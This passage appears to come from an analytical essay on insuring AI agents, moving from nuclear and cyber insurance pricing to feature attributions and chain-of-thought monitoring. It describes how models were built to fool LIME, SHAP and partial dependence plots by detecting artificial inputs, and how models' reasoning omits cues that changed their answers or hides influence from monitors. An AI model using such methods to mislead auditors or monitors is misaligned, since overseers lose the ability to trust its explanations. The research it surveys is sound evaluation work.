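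Insurers have sometimes covered rare risks without modeling them. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, who explicitly model epidemics, coped fairly well. But property insurers lost heavily on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and some had wrongly believed that their wording excluded pandemics.

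### From a reactor inspection to a premium

US nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for using an engineering explanation to price a rare disaster. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, covers plant operators' liability to the public. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes how the pool's engineers follow a facility through design, construction and operation, and how their site inspections supply information for underwriting and rating.

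Trout explains that ANI turns its inspection results into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's base premium. A plant where inspectors found overdue maintenance could pay more than an otherwise identical plant, even if neither had ever had a claim. Engineering is only part of the price. In 1981, liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, attributed most of the variation to the reactor's size and to the population and property around it, which determine how much an accident would cost regardless of the plant's condition.

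Drawing on research by John Gudgel, Trout reports that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. This is good evidence that ANI's engineers don't assign surcharges arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that the factor predicts losses. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO, so all three groups may notice and miss the same things. There have also been too few accidents to measure how much more often highly rated plants avoid them.

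### Was nuclear pricing accurate by the 1970s?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes nuclear pricing as remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s, despite very limited data. The evidence is an estimate that Chernick and colleagues worked out backwards from premiums. For property insurance, they took the part of the premium meant for losses (70%), multiplied it by the share of losses that came from accidents large enough to exhaust the policy (75%), and divided by the policy limit:

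$1.75 million × 70% × 75% / $300 million = 1/327

A premium of $1 million gives 1/571. They then adjusted for investment income, refunds and similar items, and did the same for liability insurance. They concluded that the commercial pools were pricing for a major accident about once in 400 reactor-years, with a range of roughly 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. In 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study had put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000.

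Those premiums were for 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island severely damaged a reactor core in Pennsylvania, so the insurers had already seen the event they are supposed to have predicted. The only figure from before the accident that Chernick and colleagues cite is Denenberg's 1973 estimate of 1 in 1,700, which used the liability pool's rate for its last million dollars of cover. Chernick and colleagues rejected this method because every operator had to buy the full amount, so the price of the last million might mean little. But the choice of method alone can therefore change what the insurers seem to have believed.

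Chernick and colleagues counted one accident of the relevant kind in 517 reactor-years at US light-water reactors, the standard commercial type. That count gives a 95% interval for the accident rate of about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,400 per reactor-year. The last column of the table shows, for each estimate, the chance of exactly one accident in 517 reactor-years if that estimate were right.

| Estimate | Frequency per reactor-year | Chance of exactly one accident in 517 reactor-years |
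|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, from 1973 premiums | 1 in 1,700 | 22% |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% |
| Chernick and colleagues, from 1981 premiums | 1 in 400 | 36% |

The accident favours 1 in 400 over 1 in 20,000 by about 14 to 1, but it gives little reason to prefer 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,700. The estimates also refer to somewhat different events. An insurer can face a large bill without the kind of radioactive release that the Reactor Safety Study examined. Chernick and colleagues thought a $25 million settlement after Three Mile Island might be an example.

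A premium also combines the probability of a loss with a risk load, which is payment for bearing risk. Chernick and colleagues assumed that the expense part of the premium already included any risk load. If it did not, an insurer that estimated 1 accident per 800 reactor-years and doubled its price for uncertainty would charge the same premium as one that estimated 1 per 400 and added no risk load.

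Trout argues that a later NRC study, *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), vindicated the insurers. It used precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage, and added up the estimated probability that each would have done so, rather than simply counting accidents. These estimates depend heavily on the analyst. An earlier precursor study, which the NRC (1982) passed to its licensing boards, gave between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the figure implied by the premiums. INPO's own reviewers concluded that this was about thirty times too high. According to the NRC (1983), the reviewers had allowed for safety improvements made since Three Mile Island, but had also added operating years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 onwards.

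Even a correct figure of 1 in 400 would cover only part of the loss distribution. In 1980, one accident could cost ANI at most $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the other $230 million was about 4% of that year's profits for the member companies they could check, and well under 1% of their net worth. ANI's liability limit is now $500 million per site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. Reactor owners pay for damages above that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts their contributions at up to $24.7 million a year for each of 95 reactors, or about $2.35 billion a year in total. Congress would have to approve payment for damages beyond the overall legal limit.

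An accident costing $1 billion and one costing $100 billion would therefore cost ANI about the same. ANI has to estimate how often losses reach its limit, but not how far they exceed it. The record suggests that by 1981 the insurers' prices were of a plausible size for the capped risk they carried. It does not show that they had priced a nuclear catastrophe accurately, or that they had done so before one happened.

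### Why more claims did not settle cyber prices

Cyber insurers have had far more claims than nuclear insurers, but the causes of those claims keep changing. Early policies mainly covered stolen customer data. Criminals then turned to ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, and this changed the frequency and cost of claims.

Credibility theory gives n years of relevant claims a weight of n/(n + k). If k is five years, five relevant years get a weight of 50%. If attackers have changed their methods so much that only the latest year is relevant, the weight falls to 17%, even though the insurer has just as many claims on file.

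Cyber insurance has been profitable for most of its history. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports that US cyber claims in 2017 came to 32.4% of premiums, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion. In 2020 and 2021 the ratio of claims to premiums rose sharply, and insurers quickly raised prices. Trout regards the rise in claims as a largely unforeseen effect of the pandemic, when attackers took advantage of the move to remote work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, of which Trout is the lead author, puts more emphasis on ransomware and on insurers' failure to demand better security earlier. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, claims in 2017 were a poor guide to claims in 2021.

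The profits also don't show that insurers could tell a safe company from an unsafe one. Trout acknowledges this and adds that policies exclude or tightly limit many catastrophic losses. An insurer that can raise its prices each year and exclude the losses it fears can stay profitable without a good model of each customer. Reinsurers take about half of all cyber premiums, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whereas nuclear insurers have gradually kept more of their risk.

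Knowing how attacks work did eventually help insurers. They now commonly require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity after the password, because a thief with only a stolen password can't log in. That reason is easy to state and check. But attackers, unlike hurricanes, can respond to a defense by looking for another way in.

### Why insurers could use engineering explanations

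Too few reactor cores have melted to estimate the rate from accidents alone, but engineers can count failures of the parts. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps. Records from many plants show that such a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail when needed about once in 10 million years. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, the figure becomes once in 100,000 years. Explaining how the parts could fail together lets engineers estimate the risk of accidents too rare to appear in the record, but a mistake about how the parts depend on each other makes the estimate here wrong by a factor of 100. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a shared failure by burning cables that served many safety systems.

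Engineers have disagreed about such calculations even when they could examine the plant itself. INPO's reviewers complained that the precursor study's diagrams did not adequately reflect the actual equipment. Congress's audit office, the GAO, advised the NRC not to use these probability estimates as the sole or main basis for its decisions, because there were so few data on real accidents.

Inspection reduces this problem because an engineer can check that the pump in the building matches the diagram and that somebody maintains it. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers rely on causal models and inspections because they have so few losses to analyse. Inspectors' findings can also have consequences. In one case Trout describes, after its warnings were ignored, INPO took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief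 executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The insurers could also put a cost on each stage of a failure, from failed pump to damaged core to contaminated turbine. McClure estimated that a complete meltdown would cost about $30 million if the radioactivity stayed inside the reactor vessel, and much more if it contaminated the cooling system or the turbine.

A comparable explanation of the bank's payment agent would identify a component that misreads account numbers, say once in 10 million payments, and a separate check that catches nine in ten of those errors. If each uncaught error costs $100 million and the agent makes 1 million payments a year, the annual chance of a loss is about 1% and the expected annual loss is about $1 million.

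## Do feature attributions change the estimate?

Nuclear engineers could combine failure rates for pumps because each rate was the number of failures divided by a known number of attempts. The numbers in a feature attribution instead measure how far each input pushed one output up or down. An insurer that commissioned attributions for the retailer's agent would get a ranked list of reasons for every refund, but would still have to work out what the list implies about next year's claims.

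### How the scores are calculated

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction of a complex model by fitting a simple model that approximates it near that input. For the $4,000 sofa refund, LIME would remove random words from the customer's message to create many variants and record the agent's refund probability for each. It would then fit a weighted sum of the words to those probabilities, with each word's weight serving as its score. Variants close to the original count most, and a penalty keeps the number of words small. Because the variants are random, a second run can produce different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such uncertainty.

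Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which is based on them, treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The score of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The result is the average change in the model's output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

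Suppose the retailer's agent considers only two things when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. It grants the refund with these probabilities:

| | No mention of a lawyer | Mentions a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | 10% | 20% |
| Loyal customer | 30% | 90% |

A loyal customer mentions a lawyer and gets the refund. If the baseline is a new customer who mentions no lawyer, the scores in percentage points are:

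lawyer = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 35

loyalty = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 20) = 45

The scores add up to 80 points, the gap between 90% and 10%. Mentioning a lawyer adds 10 points on its own, and loyalty adds 20. The other 50 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally between the two. A different baseline changes the scores and can reverse their order. The last row below uses a baseline in which half of customers are loyal and 1% mention a lawyer, independently of loyalty.

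| Baseline | Refund probability at baseline | Score for lawyer | Score for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, no lawyer | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Loyal customer, no lawyer | 30% | 60 | 0 |
| Average of all customers | 20% | 47 | 23 |

All three rows describe the same refund by the same agent, and none of the scores is a failure rate. Suppose one retailer gets 10 forbidden requests a year from loyal customers who mention a lawyer, and another gets 1,000. If both use this agent and the same baseline, the scores are identical, but the first retailer should expect 9 wrongful refunds and the second 900. At $4,000 each, those refunds would cost $36,000 and $3.6 million.

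A partial dependence plot describes a whole model instead of one decision. To plot a motor insurance model's predictions against age, an analyst sets every driver's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for 21, 22 and so on:

PD(age) = (1/n) × Σ f(age, other features of driver i)

An average can hide large effects on individual records. If age raises the prediction for half of the drivers and lowers it equally for the other half, the line showing the average is flat. If a model's failure probability jumps from 0% to 100% on one record in 10,000, the average moves by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody would notice that change on a chart, but that record might produce the largest loss.

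### Do the scores depend on the model?

An attribution can be evidence about a model only if it would look different for a different model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training labels but could only guess on new images. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

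Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps for a randomised network as for the trained one. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so someone who only looked at the picture could miss the change.

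*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another, so an insurer would have to check the method on the kind of task being insured.

Different methods also give different answers about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of US criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a text classifier, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the leading words in the same position. But LIME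 and SHAP agreed closely on images. Of 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses about resolving them were either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or an admission of having no answer.

Two methods that give different results may both be calculated correctly, because they define importance differently. But a policyholder who can choose among six methods can pick the one that ranks the lawyer as least important.

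### When a score does no better than guessing

Suppose two agents decide on refunds by looking only at the amount. Each approves 90% of $4,000 refunds and 10% of $0 refunds. As the amount rises above $4,000, the first agent becomes more likely to approve and the second becomes less likely. For a $4,000 refund with $0 as the baseline, the amount gets a Shapley score of 80 percentage points for both agents, because it is the only input and the scores must add up to the difference from the baseline. An actuary who sees only that score can't tell which agent is more likely to approve a $4,500 refund.

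Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would have had alone.

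The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Finally, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way nearby and another way further off, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any two ways a model might behave nearby, a rule that uses only the attribution has:

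sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule catches the behaviour, and 1 − specificity is the chance of a false alarm, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. So nobody can guarantee that the rule will do better than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply if the model is known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could show which way a feature pushed the output, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets.

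The alternative they propose is to query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an examiner wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of finding such an effect if there is one:

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)⁵ = 0.92

They calculate that testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. By the same arithmetic, 20 features would take about 200 million. Direct testing is therefore the better evidence only when an examiner knows where to look, because testing every possibility would take too many queries.

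*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose order value and shipping weight nearly always rise together, and one version of a model relies on order value while an equally accurate version relies on shipping weight. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must be wrong about one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change. The only way to avoid this is to leave the pair unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. An insurer that received a ranking before its policy began could not assume the ranking still held after the supplier retrained the model.

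### A neutral chart for a discriminatory model

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use look nothing like real data, so a dishonest supplier could detect them and hide what a model relies on. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that judged COMPAS defendants purely by race. They then added a detector that recognised altered records and switched the classifier to a harmless, made-up feature for them. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set, while every decision on real records stayed the same. A version designed against SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of defendants and left 91% of decisions on real records unchanged. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to prevent such attacks.

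Xin, Hooker and Huang did something similar with a motor insurance model and partial dependence plots in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024; published in *Insurance: Mathematics and Economics* in 2025). They used 99,918 records from a 2017 pricing competition run by the French Institute of Actuaries and trained a common type of tree-based model to predict the number of claims from 14 features. The plot for the driver's age rose from about 0.140 to 0.160 claims, according to Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*. The researchers wanted to flatten that line without changing the predictions for real drivers.

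They could do this because the plot includes drivers who don't exist. When an analyst sets every driver's age to 80, the record of a 22-year-old becomes that of an 80-year-old who has held a licence for four years. Real data contain hardly anyone like that, because age and years licensed have a correlation of 0.92.

Xin and colleagues first generated 30 artificial drivers for every real one, drawing each feature independently of the others, and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart. They then built a new model around the old one. When the network judged a record to be real, the new model returned the old prediction. When it judged a record to be artificial, the new model returned a compensating number:

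compensating number = [target − (1 − λ) × ρ] / λ

Here λ is the share of records at a given age that the network classifies as artificial, and ρ is the old model's average prediction for the rest. Suppose the network classifies half of the records at age 80 as artificial, the old model predicts an average of 0.16 claims for the rest, and the target is 0.14. The compensating number is then (0.14 − 0.5 × 0.16) / 0.5 = 0.12. At age 80 the plot shows the average of 0.16 and 0.12, which is 0.14, but an 80-year-old whom the network classifies as real still gets the old, higher prediction.

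On records the researchers had kept out of training, the line for age became nearly flat and the predictions for real drivers stayed largely the same. They also flattened the line for vehicle value in the same model by using a second classifier to identify which feature the analyst was varying. A detector that labels more records artificial flattens the plot better but also changes more real predictions. The method does not need strong correlations. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions. The researchers also made the line rise steeply for a feature with no effect.

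An auditor who plots a separate curve for every person can spot the manipulation, but curves for only the 10th and 90th percentiles largely hide it. The attack assumes that the auditor can't read the code. Access to the code may not be enough protection, though, because *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* describes a way to bend the plot by altering the data instead of the model. Huang and Hooker, in *When AI Transparency Backfires*, recommend checking what the model predicts for real groups of customers.

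In their guidelines, US insurance regulators expect insurers that use tree-based pricing models to supply plots of this kind. At a June 2026 workshop, Hooker warned that developers had built such tools to improve models, not to prove compliance, as Huang reports in *When algorithms set your premium*.

The altered model was an insurer's pricing model, and its hidden fault was unfairness rather than something that would lead to a claim. The manipulated plot misled by giving weight to drivers who don't exist. But a plot for an insured agent can mislead even without tampering, because if the agent has a rare flaw, the plot would give almost no weight to the cases that cause the loss.

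### What asthma showed about pneumonia predictions

The best argument for explanations of this general kind comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based system had learned that asthma lowers the risk, as Caruana (2017) recounts. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma tended to seek care sooner and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method.

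Testing the model on past patients would not have exposed this problem, because asthmatic patients in the records did die less often. To catch it, someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to object to it.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues later returned to pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so doctors can inspect and edit every curve. The model showed the same misleading pattern for chest pain and heart disease. The team believes the 1990s neural network had learned those patterns too, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The first inspection found a real defect but missed at least these two, because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

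Experiments with planted defects support the same conclusion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on shortcuts, such as a blurred background. The explanations they tested did not reliably expose a shortcut when the examiner didn't already know what to look for. Feature attributions also falsely indicated shortcuts in models that used none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

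Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. A separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretability reduces accuracy. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as the commercial COMPAS system, which uses more than 130 factors.

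Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and a three-rule model can't hold a conversation with a customer. The retailer could still apply the argument to part of its system. If ordinary software blocks every refund above $500 until an employee approves it, an actuary can read the rule, test it and lower the severity estimate, regardless of how the language model works. But the apartment-price experiments showed that readable rules don't guarantee good judgement.

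### What changes when the model is a language model?

These experiments used image classifiers, tabular models and a small text classifier, and most of them date from 2018 to 2022. Scoring the inputs of a language model agent involves more choices. The examiner has to decide whether to score words, sentences or whole documents, and what to put in place of a deleted passage. The output could be the agent's next word, its refund command or a whole series of actions. Each choice can change the scores, just as the baseline did for the loyal customer. A long conversation also has far more than 20 features, so nobody could test every combination. (Attribution graphs, which trace influence through a model's internal components, belong with circuits.)

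Text is easier to work with in one respect, because an examiner can remove the sentence about the lawyer, rewrite the message so that it still reads like something a customer would send, and run the agent again. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this direct query of the agent, because the query uses no attribution score and a sentence is either present or absent, so it doesn't vary continuously. The examiner can then use attribution, which takes little compute, to choose which of thousands of sentences to test this way.

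### From a suspicious score to a surcharge

Suppose the retailer's examiners notice high scores for sentences about lawyers. They write 1,000 forbidden refund requests that mention one, and the agent grants 300. The retailer's logs show about 100 such requests a year, with an average value of $4,000. The extra expected loss is:

100 × 30% × $4,000 = $120,000 a year

If the earlier tests included no such requests, the expected loss rises from $200,000 to $320,000, and the insurer can justify a surcharge or insist on a repair. The examiners might never have run the test without the attribution, although it supplied none of the three numbers in that calculation. An attribution can also show that a test record is worthless. If the agent passed its tests by reading a leftover "refund refused" tag that live messages don't have, the actuary should discard the 3 failures in 60,000 conversations and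 start again.

A clean report is worth much less. For the bank's payment agent, suppose that examiners who read attributions report a dangerous shortcut in 30% of flawed agents and, wrongly, in 5% of sound ones. With the same 5% starting chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Examiners' report | Chance of a flaw | Expected annual loss | 99.5% TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 5% | $595,000 | $100 million |
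| Shortcut found | 24% | $2.48 million | $100 million |
| No shortcut found | 3.7% | $470,000 | $94 million |

A finding multiplies the expected loss by about four, while a clean report lowers it by about a fifth and barely changes the tail. Attributions are mainly useful for estimating the frequency of failures with a recognisable trigger. They don't measure what a failure costs. They can affect the tail if they lead examiners to a trigger for a large loss, but finding nothing is weak evidence that no such trigger exists.

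The 30% and 5% are invented. Before an insurer gives a discount for a clean report, researchers could measure the real rates by planting shortcuts in some agents, including a few with very rare triggers, and giving the agents to examiners who don't know what to look for. A second group should test the agents directly on the same budget, without attributions, since the insurer could buy that testing instead. Someone independent of the policyholder would have to calculate the attribution scores, on the version of the agent that the policy covers. The researchers would need about 80 flawed agents to measure a detection rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

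## Does a model's written reasoning change the estimate?

Unlike a feature attribution, which is a list of scores, a chain of thought is in plain language. The retailer's agent justified the sofa refund by citing a manufacturing defect, and an actuary can immediately compare that reason with the returns policy. Researchers also find such text persuasive. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

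An insurer might want a faithful account of why the agent issued the refund, or might settle for a warning sign that tends to appear when the agent is making a costly mistake.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

In the usual test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch. If the model's written reasoning never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer.

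*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added cues to the prompt, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short at various points and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The model's answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helped.

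The model needed the reasoning far more for algebra, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions accuracy was 96% either way. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. If so, the text before a routine refund may have had little to do with the decision. (The title of a later critique, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, points to another possibility, that this kind of measure partly reflects how good a model is at the task.)

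In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer, so an actuary should not trust an explanation more because it is long.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and similar cues. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 runs, and in 69.7% of those the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Young also cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That pattern would be useful to an insurer, but it comes from one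 model solving logic puzzles.

The cue test measures how often a cue changes the agent's decision and how often the agent's written reasoning then mentions the cue. The insurer needs only the first rate to estimate the loss. In the earlier example, the agent granted 30% of the forbidden refund requests that mentioned a lawyer, at an expected cost of $120,000 a year. Suppose it would have refused them all if they hadn't mentioned a lawyer. The cost is the same whether or not its reasoning mentions the lawyer. The disclosure rate matters if the insurer tries to find these refunds by reading logs. Of the 30 wrongful refunds in a year, it would find about 12 at Seed's disclosure rate and 27 at DeepSeek's, and would estimate the annual loss at $48,000 or $108,000 instead of $120,000.

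The disclosure rate depends on the cue. In Young's experiment it was 79.4% for answers supposedly obtained through unauthorised access and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. An insurer that knew the rate for a trigger could divide by it to correct the count, but it can't know the rate for a trigger nobody has found yet.

### How firm are these percentages?

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests, but part of the gap may come from how each team defined disclosure. Young (2026) isolated that effect in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* by scoring the same 10,276 runs three ways. A search for telltale phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of the runs. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining runs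 raised the figure to 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was asked whether the answer depended on the cue and counted 69.7% of the runs as disclosures.

| Cue | Phrase search plus panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose the answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
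| The answer came from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The clearest example is the professor, whom the reasoning almost always mentioned, though the judge often decided that the mention had nothing to do with the answer. The scoring method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with the single judge. If an insurer gave a discount for a high faithfulness score, whether a model qualified might therefore depend on which scoring method was used.

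Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a network, and that the test wrongly counts this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the test had labeled unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

Those other measures also have problems. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that every measure is a proxy, because nobody has a direct record of a model's underlying reasoning to compare with the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked several new measures on two models that a separate test of disclosure had already ranked. All the measures detected a difference between the models, but one ranked the less faithful model higher.

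Even a perfectly scored disclosure rate gives only the numerator of a likelihood ratio, the chance that the reasoning mentions a cue when the cue changed the answer. An insurer also needs the denominator, the chance of a mention when the cue changed nothing. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the test discards information when the model keeps its answer. Suppose an agent's reasoning mentions the lawyer in 70% of the refunds that the lawyer caused. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 7 if the reasoning also mentions the lawyer in 10% of other refunds, but only 1 if it does so in 70% of them.

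### Scoring the reader instead of the reasoning

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader, usually another AI model called a monitor, can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Researchers can measure it without knowing what happened inside the model. They take cases where they know whether the behaviour occurred, then count how often the monitor catches it and how often the monitor raises a false alarm. The bank's actuary used the same two rates for the examiners.

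METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the best-known case for this approach in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave three models maths problems that the models couldn't solve unaided, along with a clue to each answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. A monitor read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had really solved the problem. For comparison, it also read solutions to easier problems given without clues.

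The monitor caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, with false alarms in 3.8% of the honest solutions. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 26 for an alarm and about 0.007 for no alarm. The reasoning often didn't mention simple clues, but the monitor still caught about 99% of their uses, perhaps because an answer without a convincing solution is suspicious. When a clue was too complicated to use without writing out some steps, the reasoning nearly always included those steps. Among 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly showed neither the steps nor the clue.

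These rates are much better than those human readers achieved with explanations in the experiments described earlier. But METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which it acknowledges may have made them mention the clues more often. Cheating on a maths problem is also easier to recognise than a mistaken reading of a returns policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent, less encouraging results on tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. In some tests, a monitor has to detect whether a change to the model's instructions or surroundings affected the model's answer. In others, it has to identify the steps the model took, or whether the result has a certain property, such as involving cheating on a coding task. The monitor sees only the model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

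Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, but they did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. In one test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently. Astra's final answers, though, mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

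OpenAI scores each monitor by multiplying its hit rate by the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. The score works for comparing models, but an actuary needs the two rates separately. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of flawed agents and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, while another catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%. Both score 0.72. For the bank's payment agent, which has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, a clear result lowers the expected loss from $595,000 to $165,000 if it comes from the first monitor, but only to $214,000 if it comes from the second.

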